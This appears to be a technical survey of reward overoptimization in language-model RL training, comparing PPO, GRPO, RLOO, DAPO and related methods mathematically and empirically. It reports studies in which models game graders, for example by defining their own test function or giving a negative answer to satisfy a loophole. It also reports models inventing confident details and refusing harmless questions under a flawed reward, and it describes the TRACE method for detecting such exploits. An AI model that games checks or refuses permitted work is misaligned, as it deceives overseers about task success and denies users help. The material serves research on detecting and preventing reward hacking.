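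This is a rare case in which an optimizer improved while the reward model, the policy and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. The penalized run reaches a given reward-model score at a smaller divergence. A developer who limits divergence would therefore get equally good answers with a higher reward-model score. But one who stops at a target score could get worse answers, because the penalized run would stop at a smaller divergence, which before the gold peak means lower gold reward.

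Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO's clip discourages large moves away from the most recent policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the base policy. They could not explain why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues reported a case where a KL penalty stopped reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task) but had a serious drawback. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with GRPO. The automatic grader had a loophole that let a program define its own test function and get the same reward as a correct solution if that function ran without an error. Before this training, the model never used the loophole. After training without a KL penalty,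 it used the loophole in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the instructions that preceded the problem.

A base-policy penalty with a weight of 0.05 reduced this to zero. But the share of problems the model really solved stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. Under the instructions used in training, accuracy was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after training without the penalty and 40.7% after training with it. These gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and the paper reports only one weight for this penalty.

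The same paper shows that hacking can be suppressed without eliminating learning. The team moved the penalty so that it applied only when the model answered without special instructions, while training continued under the programming instructions. Hacking then stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy under the training instructions was 44.2%. Moving the penalty evidently affected hacking and the useful changes differently, a difference that can't be seen from total divergence alone.

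### Why equal divergence is a poor yardstick

Gao and colleagues advise against comparing two algorithms by their gold reward at the same KL divergence. Divergence works well for comparing runs of one method, where it gives smooth and predictable curves, but different methods use it so differently that it doesn't measure how much each has optimized.

Their reason is that divergence counts every change in the policy's behavior, whether or not the change affects the reward. Suppose an answer has ten places where the base policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. A policy that always uses the first synonym is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, from the base policy, although its answers are no better or worse. Suppose instead that the base policy refuses a certain request half the time. A policy that always refuses is only 0.69 nats away, although it never answers the request.

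An algorithm that makes many changes unrelated to the reward will therefore look safe on a chart of gold reward against divergence, because those changes add to the divergence and its gold reward peaks at a higher value of it. In the invented example, PPO has a much higher gold reward than best-of-n at 25 nats, but this does not show that PPO is more resistant to overoptimization, since it may have optimized less by that point.

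Comparing the methods at equal divergence is still the right way to measure efficiency per nat. Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing overoptimization, because both methods optimize it. It is still imperfect, because two policies can reach the same proxy reward in different ways, as PPO's larger gap early in training shows.

### Limits and later comparisons

The 2022 team used mostly default PPO settings and said that other settings might give other trends. All the reported results come from one set of instruction prompts, although the team saw similar-looking curves when models answered questions using a web browser. The models were all of the GPT-3 generation. The gold and proxy reward models shared an architecture and may have shared errors that a human rater would notice. The team expected its laws to fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which these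 models could not do.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the best-of-n law closely fitted their results with newer, publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, for n up to 1,024. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a different formula, based on a square root and a logarithm, that fits several optimization methods.

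Kim and colleagues also compared best-of-64 with PPO, using ten reward models for a 7-billion-parameter policy and nine for an 8-billion-parameter one. Best-of-64 solved more problems in all 19 cases. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, its accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% depending on the reward model, while PPO's ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%. The reward model that gave 56.2% with best-of-64 gave 29.4% with PPO.

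The PPO runs used very small learning rates and a base-policy penalty, and their narrow range of results suggests that they hardly changed the policy, so this result does not show that PPO overoptimized. The comparison also does not match the two methods on divergence or proxy reward, and best-of-64 has to generate 64 solutions for every problem. The differences between reward models are more informative. The team measured how far proxy and gold reward drifted apart for each reward model under best-of-n, and this measure accounted for more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO. Reward models that failed under one method tended to do badly under the other.

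In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between selecting answers and training a policy. They compared best-of-n with RLOO, a method related to PPO that replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. The policies and proxy reward models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter reward models supplied the gold reward. After 600 steps of RLOO, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

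With a policy and a proxy both built on Qwen, the team removed the formatting from answers and scored them again. Formatting explained none of the unmatched reward at step 100, but 35% of it by step 600. Best-of-n, which only selects among the base policy's answers, showed no such effect, even with 256 samples per prompt. But best-of-256 moves at most about 4.5 nats from the base policy, so part of the difference may come from distance rather than the method.

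Gold reward in these runs leveled off and did not collapse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the base-policy penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. In single runs at other penalty strengths, gold reward fell after its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 with stronger ones.

The kind of exploit depended on the reward model. The team asked the two policies about studies, laws and novels that do not exist. Before training, the policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After RLOO against a Qwen-based reward model, which scored confident details highly, the rates rose to 97% and 100%. After RLOO against a Llama-based reward model of nearly equal accuracy, they fell to 17% and 30%, but the policies also left more ordinary factual questions unanswered. That share rose from 10% to 67% for one policy and from 21% to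 98% for the other. Instead of answering, the policies typically explained how to look up the answer.

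## What GRPO actually optimizes

PPO with a KL penalty optimizes toward the tilted policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a similar algorithm that takes less compute, but it rescales the reward and uses a different penalty, and both changes move the optimum. GRPO can therefore end up at a more extreme policy than the tilted one even if it is no better at optimizing.

### From a group of answers to an update

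*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of G answers, and the reward model scores all of them. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the group's mean score and s is its standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying all four scores by ten, or dividing them by a hundred, would leave these advantages unchanged.

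Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped update, averages it over the tokens of each answer, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

GRPO replaces PPO's critic with the group's mean score. Dropping this second network saves a lot of memory, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes as one reason for GRPO's success. The drawback is that GRPO gives good and bad steps in the same answer equal credit. The DeepSeekMath team also tried a version that scores each reasoning step separately, and it performed better.

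The team sampled 64 answers per question and gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. It updated the policy only once per batch, so the policy being trained was the same one that generated the answers. Every probability ratio was therefore 1, and the clip had no effect.

### A penalty in the opposite direction

GRPO estimates the divergence from the base policy with a formula based on the ratio q = π₀(y)/π(y):

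q − ln q − 1

Averaged over answers from the current policy, this equals KL(π, π₀), the usual divergence, because q averages to 1. But training depends on how the estimate changes when the policy changes, and here the formula is misleading. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out its slope. For an answer y, the slope is 1 − π₀(y)/π(y). The 1 makes no difference, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 anyway, and the rest is the slope of a different quantity:

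KL(π₀, π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

GRPO's penalty is the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction from usual, averaged over what the base policy writes instead of what the trained policy writes. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% gives a divergence of 1.61 nats in the usual direction but only 0.64 nats in the opposite one. Raising it to 100% gives 4.6 nats in the usual direction but an infinite divergence in the opposite one, because the trained policy would then never give answers that the base policy gives 99% of the time. GRPO therefore penalizes promoting a rare answer fairly lightly, but prevents the policy from dropping any other answer completely.

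Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether DeepSeek intended this. The company later corrected the slope in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that wrote the answer. The report says the original formula could put unlimited weight on tokens that were much less likely under the trained policy than under the base policy, which made training unstable. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says nearly every GRPO implementation still gets this wrong.

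### Where training settles

Training settles at a stationary policy, where the average update is zero. Vojnovic and Yun derived a condition for GRPO's stationary policy, which simplifies to

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/λ).

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and A(y) is the average advantage of answer y when the policy generates the other answers in the group. The tilted policy multiplies the base probability by e^(r(y)/λ)/Z instead.

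The denominator must stay positive, so training cannot converge until even the best answer's average advantage is below λ. With λ = 0.04, the best answer's reward must be, on average, less than 0.04 standard deviations above its group's mean. The policy can meet this condition by giving the best answer so often that most answers in the group are copies of it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, where a has the higher score but the base policy gives it only 1% of the time. With groups of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the two answers differ, however close their scores. If both answers are the same, their advantages are zero. When the policy gives a with probability p, answer a meets b with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. The condition becomes

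p (1 − (1 − p)/0.04) = 0.01,

which rearranges to p² − 0.96p − 0.0004 = 0. The positive solution is p = 0.9604. Vojnovic and Yun's closed form for this case,

p = ½ [1 − λ + √((1 − λ)² + 4λp₀)],

where p₀ is the base probability, gives the same number. The starting point hardly matters. A base probability of one in a million leads to 96.0%, and a base probability of 50% leads to 98.0%. Only an answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays where it is.

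The score difference doesn't appear in the calculation at all. For the tilted policy with the same λ, it decides everything:

| Score difference | Share of people predicted to prefer a | Tilted policy gives a | GRPO gives a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.04 | 51.0% | 2.7% | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | over 99.9999% | 96.0% |

The second column uses the formula that links reward-model scores to human choices. At a difference of 0.04, the reward model predicts that people would be almost evenly split, and a small error in the scores could easily reverse their order. This difference barely changes the tilted policy, but GRPO makes a rare answer the usual one. At a difference of 1, the tilted policy is more extreme than GRPO's and gives b about once in 700 million answers. The two policies are equally extreme at a difference of about 0.31.

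GRPO amplifies small differences in proxy reward and is insensitive to the size of large ones. GRPO and PPO would produce different policies even if both ran to completion, so they do not differ only in how strongly they optimize.

With groups of two, the conclusion also holds for prompts with many possible answers, as long as no two scores are equal. The highest-scoring answer then beats every answer except a copy of itself, so its average advantage is again 1 minus its probability. The policy can settle only when this advantage is below 0.04, so it must give the highest-scoring answer more than 96% of the time. For a language model, this answer might be one of the bizarre strings that a direct search of the reward model finds, although real runs are unlikely to last long enough to sample it.

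### Which change does what

In the two-answer example, the reversed penalty keeps GRPO at 96%. If GRPO still divided by the standard deviation but used the penalty in its usual direction, any score difference, however small, would multiply the odds of a by e²⁵, and the policy would give b only about once in 700 million answers.

Removing the division but keeping the reversed penalty makes the result depend on the score difference again. With large groups, the better answer's probability would end at 10% for a difference of 0.04 and at 96% for a difference of 1. When Vojnovic and Yun undo both changes, they recover the standard RLHF objective, so the target is again a tilted policy.

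A simpler repair is to subtract the penalty from each answer's score before computing the advantages, as RLHF with PPO usually does. Under the tilted policy, the score minus λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals λ ln Z for every answer. All advantages are then zero, so training settles at that policy even if GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* recommends subtracting the penalty this way, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that doing so without the division gives an unbiased gradient of the RLHF objective.

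### Larger groups

Most runs sample more than two answers per group, which makes GRPO more extreme in the example with two possible answers. The better answer's final probability is about 99.5% with groups of 64 and approaches 99.8% as groups become very large.

With more than two possible answers, the size of a difference matters again, but only relative to the spread of scores in the group. If one answer scores 5 and three others score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the advantages are 1.73 for the outlier and between −0.58 and −0.57 for the rest. The outlier would get 1.73 even if it scored 500, because no advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1). This limits how strongly one extremely high score can influence the policy in a single step.

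The spread also shrinks as training goes on. Once the policy usually gives similar answers to a prompt, their scores are close together, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as a penalty whose effective weight is λ times the standard deviation, so it weakens as the policy concentrates on one answer. With a learned reward model, weakening the penalty at this stage could be harmful, because the small score differences between similar answers are more likely to be errors.

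### Do real runs end where the mathematics predicts?

Vojnovic and Yun treat each answer as a single choice, whereas a language model builds it token by token. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested similar predictions on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The model answered four-option questions with a single letter, so the team could read the policy's exact probabilities. Most runs left out the base-policy penalty and the division by the standard deviation. All 12 runs with a closed-form prediction ended very close to it, and GRPO with groups of two put all its probability on the best option. Runs that included the division, with groups of 4 and 8, also ended within one percentage point of the predicted probability for every option.

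In one of the same experiments, the algorithm itself made the policy extreme. The model answered opinion-survey questions and was rewarded for matching the spread of human answers. The reward included a penalty when two answers in a group were the same. In a group of two, that penalty is equal for both answers, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Under GRPO, the policy collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With the same reward and an update that correctly counted each answer's effect on the other, the error fell to 0.08.

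Ordinary reward models score each answer separately, so this failure doesn't apply to them. But the failure shows that an algorithm can drive a policy to an extreme that the reward does not favor.

Long answers and rare exploits are a harder test of the two-answer formula. In the programming runs of Zhao and colleagues, a penalty weight of 0.05 was enough to stop GRPO from exploiting the grader, although the formula would predict that the policy uses a higher-scoring exploit about 95% of the time. But the formula describes the end point of unlimited training in which the policy samples both answers, and the untrained model had never used the loophole. A penalty too weak to change that end point may still slow the policy's movement toward it enough to matter.

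### Removing the standard deviation, the length and the penalty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two unintended biases in GRPO and proposed a version without them, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right").

One bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Dividing by it multiplies the update by 2 at a success rate of 50% and by about 10 at 1%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO then maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, which is very steep near 0 and near 1. Both are highest at p = 1, so for a single question the division doesn't change the optimum, only the path to it. It does change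 the optimum when improving on one question makes the model worse at another.

The other bias comes from averaging over the tokens of each answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Because the penalty per token is smaller for longer wrong answers, the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO and solved problems about as well. So when answers get longer during a GRPO run, the reward model may not be the only cause. The paper also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined.

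Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group mean, which does not change the average update when each answer's score is independent of the others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore treats the standard deviation as the main difference between these methods. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO leaves out groups where it is zero.

Many teams also drop the base-policy penalty. *Learning on the Job* (2025), for instance, trains with GRPO and no penalty. Removing it saves the memory and computation that the base policy would use during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that removing it is also safe when a program checks answers against known solutions, because the program, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. This argument does not apply to learned reward models or to programs with loopholes.

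As the penalty weight λ approaches zero, the tilted policy and GRPO's stationary policy both put all their probability on the highest-scoring answer. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calculated the average course of training for a policy with three possible actions. One action always earned an easy reward, such as one for brevity, and another usually earned an equally weighted but harder reward, such as one for correctness. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact gradient all favored the harder action at first but eventually switched to the easy one. The paper proved that, for GRPO, this happens from any starting point. The fault was in the reward, because the easy action had the higher average total and an ideal optimizer would also have chosen it.

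Training may still need some constraint to remain stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch got worse over time under GRPO without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of each attempt. Like PPO's clip, that penalty limited divergence from the policy that had generated the batch, not from a base policy.

### Training on random rewards

Training with random rewards can isolate an algorithm's own biases. If every answer gets a random score, all policies have the same expected reward, so an unbiased algorithm should not push the policy in any particular direction on average.

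Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the MATH dataset using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics, first with correct rewards and then with random ones. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient closely, improved accuracy with correct rewards and left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards, and the direction depended on chance. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another.

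The next test used a problem with two choices that were equally good on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, favored neither choice. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely under the base policy.

The clip is a more likely cause of this drift than dividing by the standard deviation, because it lets a common token gain more probability in one round than a rare one. The division cannot explain the drift on its own. When scores are random, each answer is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, with or without the division. Some researchers have used the clip's asymmetry to explain why random rewards can improve mathematics scores, proposing that clipping amplifies useful behavior the model already had.

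Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same kind of model with GRPO and coin-flip rewards, with and without the clip. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it and sometimes fell with it. But the clip did make the policy less varied, while policies trained without it became more varied. Clipping therefore seems to concentrate the policy on fewer answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

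Removing the clip can make training unstable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on a mathematics test within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150 when its updates became too large.

### Can GRPO find a rare optimum?

The stationary policy suggests that a rare, high-scoring answer will take over. This can be consistent with the random-reward tests, which suggest that GRPO favors answers that are already common, because the two results apply at different stages.

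GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the policy samples it. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, about one in 16,000 groups of 64 will include it. DeepSeekMath used 144,000 training questions, so one pass with 64 answers each would produce the exploit about nine times, assuming it worked on every question. If it worked on only one question, the policy would almost certainly never sample it. GRPO is therefore much more likely to find flaws that apply to many prompts, such as a reward model's bias towards confident details, than a strange string that scores well on one. If the policy concentrates on common answers during training, rare exploits become even harder to find.

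Once the exploit appears, dividing by the standard deviation strongly reinforces it. One success among 64 answers gets an advantage of 7.9, compared with 0.98 under Dr. GRPO. The advantage is still 7.9 when the reward model scores the exploit only slightly above the other answers, provided those all receive the same score.

DeepSeekMath's results suggest that the search is the harder part. Training made the model's most common answer correct more often, but it did not increase the share of questions for which at least one of many sampled answers was correct. GRPO made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so GRPO would probably have made exploits of that model's flaws more frequent in the same way, starting with those the language model already produced fairly often.

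## PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DAPO under the same flawed reward

PPO, GRPO and their relatives all learn from answers that the policy samples, so they tend to find the same exploits. They could still differ in how fast they reinforce those exploits and how much they change the rest of the policy. A fair comparison has to use the same base policy, data and reward for each algorithm. Most experiments of this kind use a fairly good reward and measure how far each algorithm raises it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a deliberately terrible reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, and the algorithms did clearly different amounts of damage.

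### What RLOO and DAPO change

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), like GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and needs no critic. An answer's advantage is its own score minus the mean score of the other answers in the group. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the advantages are −0.40, −0.13, 0.13 and 0.40. Each advantage is 4/3 times the difference between the answer's score and the group mean. For a group of G answers, the factor is G/(G − 1). According to *What Broke & Why*, leaving out an answer's own score has a modest practical effect.

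A bigger difference is that RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it gives less weight than GRPO to rare successes, including rare exploits. For scores of 1 or 0, the formulas in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) give a prompt with a 1% success rate 4% as much weight as a prompt with a 50% rate under RLOO, and 20% as much under GRPO.

In RLHF, RLOO usually subtracts the base-policy penalty from each score, as PPO does, so its target is also the tilted policy.

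DAPO modifies GRPO in three main ways. First, it raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but leaves the lower one unchanged. A token that starts at 1% probability can then reach about 12% after ten rounds, compared with 6% under the old limit. Second, it discards groups in which every answer has the same score and samples others in their place. If 1% of answers succeed and each group has eight answers, only about 8% of groups contain both successes and failures, so filling a batch with such groups takes about 13 times as many samples. Third, DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group together, so longer answers count for more. Its standard objective also has no base-policy penalty.

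The wider clip could help a policy learn rare exploits by letting the probabilities of uncommon tokens grow faster, and the filter could help by concentrating training on prompts where only some answers succeed. But they don't always make DAPO a better optimizer. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tested them on general reasoning problems. The filter did not improve performance, and DAPO without it had the best overall results.

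### From PPO to simpler methods

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of PPO, then the standard algorithm for RLHF, was unnecessary. PPO's clip and critic protect against noisy updates, which can ruin a policy that starts from random behavior. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates are less noisy. In the paper's PPO runs, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

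The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on dialogues from Anthropic, using the same reward model for every algorithm. RLOO earned the highest proxy reward on held-out prompts, and even a plain policy-gradient method beat PPO. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers. With four samples per prompt, RLOO won 77.9% of comparisons on summaries and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogues with a Llama model, RLOO won 64.1% and PPO 32.0%. PPO's answers there averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so some of that gap may come from an unusually poor PPO run.

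The better optimizer gave better answers here, even though the team evaluated each run at its highest proxy reward rather than at its best quality. Severe overoptimization would probably have produced a low win rate. But the team was not studying overoptimization and had no gold reward to track during training.

They also compared RLOO with RAFT, a method that samples several answers and trains the policy to imitate the best one. With a weak penalty for diverging from the base policy, both methods ended at the same divergence, but RLOO had the higher proxy reward. With stronger penalties, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and diverged further from the base policy. RLOO therefore gained more reward per nat of divergence than RAFT in these runs.

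### Proxy reward at the same divergence

RLOO's lead over PPO in *Back to Basics* was a lead in reward after similar training, which might come from speed alone. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested efficiency more directly by comparing PPO with an algorithm built around the tilted policy. Instead of training a policy and a critic separately, this algorithm, KLQ, trains a single function Q, which estimates the future reward, after penalties, of choosing token a when the text so far is s:

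Q(s, a) = λ ln(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) + V(s)

Here λ is the weight of the base-policy penalty, and V(s) is the value of the text before the token. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

so the policy is always the base policy tilted towards tokens with a high Q. The team proved that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that uses KL penalties instead of the clip.

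They trained 1-billion-parameter models on summaries and dialogues with many different penalty weights, then plotted final proxy reward against divergence. The two algorithms had almost the same frontier on both datasets, so the better-motivated one was not visibly more efficient. The team attributed most of the remaining differences to noise.

GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers at every penalty weight. This is possible in principle, because policies with the same reward and divergence can still differ if they lie well below the tilted policy's frontier. But the evidence is weak, because the judge saw the same 32 prompts at every penalty weight. Even with 32 independent comparisons, the win rate between two equally good models would often be 9 percentage points or more away from 50%.

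He, Qu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that their algorithm, DAR, clearly improves on PPO, RLOO and GRPO. DAR applies a share α of the KL penalty to divergence from the base policy π₀ and the rest to divergence from π_t, the current policy at step t. It then trains the policy to imitate its own samples, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. In a chart of proxy reward against divergence, DAR did best on all three datasets.

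However, the chart does not measure divergence in the same way for every algorithm. For DAR, it uses the split penalty,

α KL(π, π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π, π_t).

As training settles, the new policy π is almost the same as π_t, so the second term nearly disappears. With α = 0.1, a value the team used in other tests, a policy 20 nats from its base policy would appear on the chart at about 2 nats. The chart therefore doesn't show that DAR gains more reward per nat of divergence from the base policy.

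DAR's target also turns out to be a familiar one. With β as the total penalty weight, the best next policy is proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α) e^(A/β). When training has settled, the next policy equals the current one, and solving for it gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(A(y)/(αβ)).

This is a tilted policy with λ = αβ. In this idealized case, setting α = 0.1 has the same effect on the final policy as weakening an ordinary base-policy penalty tenfold. Consistent with this, lowering α in the team's tests improved performance but made answers longer. At α = 0, with no pull towards the base policy, answers became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended properly.

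DAR did produce good answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model supplied the reward, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's. Averaged over the three datasets, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons, GRPO 85.2%, RLOO 83.5% and PPO 78.8%. With newer models and judges, DAR won 82.6%, RLOO 76.7%, GRPO 75.2% and PPO 65.0%. RLOO and GRPO were within 2 points of each other both times. The first results use each method's best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline in quality.

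### A reward for refusing everything

Yao and colleagues asked which algorithm does the least harm when the reward is bad. They used GRPO, RLOO and DAPO to train models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Some questions were harmless, and others were risky enough that the model should refuse. Each run went through 500 training questions twice and sampled eight answers per question on each pass, or 8,000 answers in total.

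The reward depended only on the answer's text, not on the image or the question. The exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" scored 5, any other answer containing "sorry" or "cannot" scored 1, and everything else scored −1. Answers longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. The highest-scoring policy therefore refuses every question with that exact phrase, which is right for risky questions but useless for harmless ones.

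A 235-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. It received the image, the question, a reference answer and a risk-level label, and classified each answer as reward hacking or not. Under its instructions, a refusal did not always count as hacking. In a separate comparison, it scored the answers from before and after training on a 0–10 scale.

| Algorithm | Speed of reward growth (2B model) | Hacking rate, 2B | Hacking rate, 4B | Hacking rate, 8B |
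|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Fastest | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | Second | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | Slowest | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |

With the 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO optimized most slowly and hacked least, while RLOO and DAPO had almost the same hacking rate. RLOO's rate stayed well above GRPO's at every size, but DAPO went from roughly matching RLOO to having the lowest rate as model size increased. The paper shows reward curves only for the smallest model, so it is unclear whether DAPO also optimized more slowly at the larger sizes.

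The pattern on harmless questions was similar. After RLOO training, the judge scored 79.5% of the smallest model's answers lower than before, and 86.1% of the largest model's. For DAPO, the share fell from 78.2% for the smallest model to 73.9% for the largest.

The gap between RLOO and GRPO is at least 14 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to the choice of the 500 test questions alone. DAPO's small lead over GRPO at 8 billion parameters could easily be chance. The paper reports no repeat runs, so variation between training runs could also affect any of these figures.

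### Speed or susceptibility?

Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable and that developers should avoid RLOO. But they compared the algorithms after the same number of passes through the data, without matching them on divergence or proxy reward, so the faster algorithm may just have moved further towards the same bad policy.

With a penalty weight of 0.04, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of the refusal phrase, relative to an answer that scores 1, by e¹⁰⁰. GRPO's stationary policy would also give the phrase nearly every time, so with unlimited training both RLOO and GRPO should refuse almost everything. The hacking rates after 8,000 samples therefore mostly reflect how fast each algorithm learns to refuse, and stopping RLOO earlier might have given results like GRPO's.

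RLOO may even have trained its policies to refuse every question. If the judge accepts refusals of risky questions, such a policy's hacking rate equals the share of harmless questions in the test. A test with two harmless questions for every risky one would give a rate of 67%, close to RLOO's rate at all three sizes and DAPO's at the smallest. This is a guess, because the paper does not report the mix of questions in this test.

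The penalty also restrained the algorithms unequally, although its weight was 0.04 in every run. RLOO subtracts the penalty directly from the score, whereas GRPO's effective weight is 0.04 times the group's standard deviation. In a group where four answers score 5 and four score −1, the standard deviation is 3 and GRPO's effective weight is 0.12, three times RLOO's. In a group where one answer scores 1 and the rest score −1, it is only 0.026. GRPO's penalty therefore becomes relatively stronger once the policy starts to produce the exact phrase.

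Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower hacking rate to its normalization, which they say dilutes extreme rewards. If one answer in eight scores 5 and the others score −1, the high-scoring answer has an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the size of each update automatically, would cancel part of this difference. The difference would also reverse if every reward were ten times smaller, because RLOO's advantage would fall to 0.6 while GRPO's would stay at 2.65. Any protection from normalization could therefore disappear with a reward model whose scores lie close together.

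The explanation for DAPO is weaker. The paper credits DAPO's separate clip limits for its improvement at larger sizes, but the listed settings include only a single clip range of 0.2, with no higher upper limit and no filtering of groups. According to the same list, DAPO shared GRPO's other settings, including its KL penalty. This version of DAPO may therefore have differed from GRPO in little more than how it averaged over tokens.

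Changing the reward had an effect of similar size. In separate GRPO runs with the 2-billion-parameter model, the team first used a reward that mainly checked whether the model refused when it should. Adding a comparison with a reference answer cut the hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5%. With this second reward, a 32-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

### Both algorithms learn the same loophole

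GRPO can still learn to exploit some flawed rewards. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against an unreliable checker raised the average share of answers that exploited the checker from 56.2% to 97.8%, while correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The direction was the same with all five random seeds, and each run used only 320 sampled answers. The exploit was already common before training, so the policy did not have to discover it.

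In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted loopholes in mathematics and programming problems and trained several models with RLOO. In one version, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. One model trained with the second loophole worked through a problem, arrived at 22 and gave −22 as its final answer.

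To detect such exploits, the team cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. A model that solves the problem honestly needs most of its reasoning to earn the reward, while one that copies a leaked answer can earn it almost from the start. Their score, TRACE, is higher when the model needs less of its reasoning to earn the reward. During RLOO training, the score rose sharply as a model began to use a loophole and stayed flat for a model trained without one.

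The team then repeated the test with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and saw the same rise. Both algorithms had learned to exploit the reward, but the team did not compare how quickly they learned or how often the final models exploited it. The replication therefore neither supports nor contradicts the ranking that Yao and colleagues found.

Another test varied how hard the loophole was to use. The prompt contained a calculation that led to the answer in one, two or three steps, instead of the answer itself. Models took longer to learn the harder versions, but the reward eventually came close to its maximum of 1 in every case.

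Divergence from the base policy did not help detect the exploit, because it grew in much the same way whether or not the training data contained the loophole.

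## Direct preference optimization: overoptimization without a separate reward model

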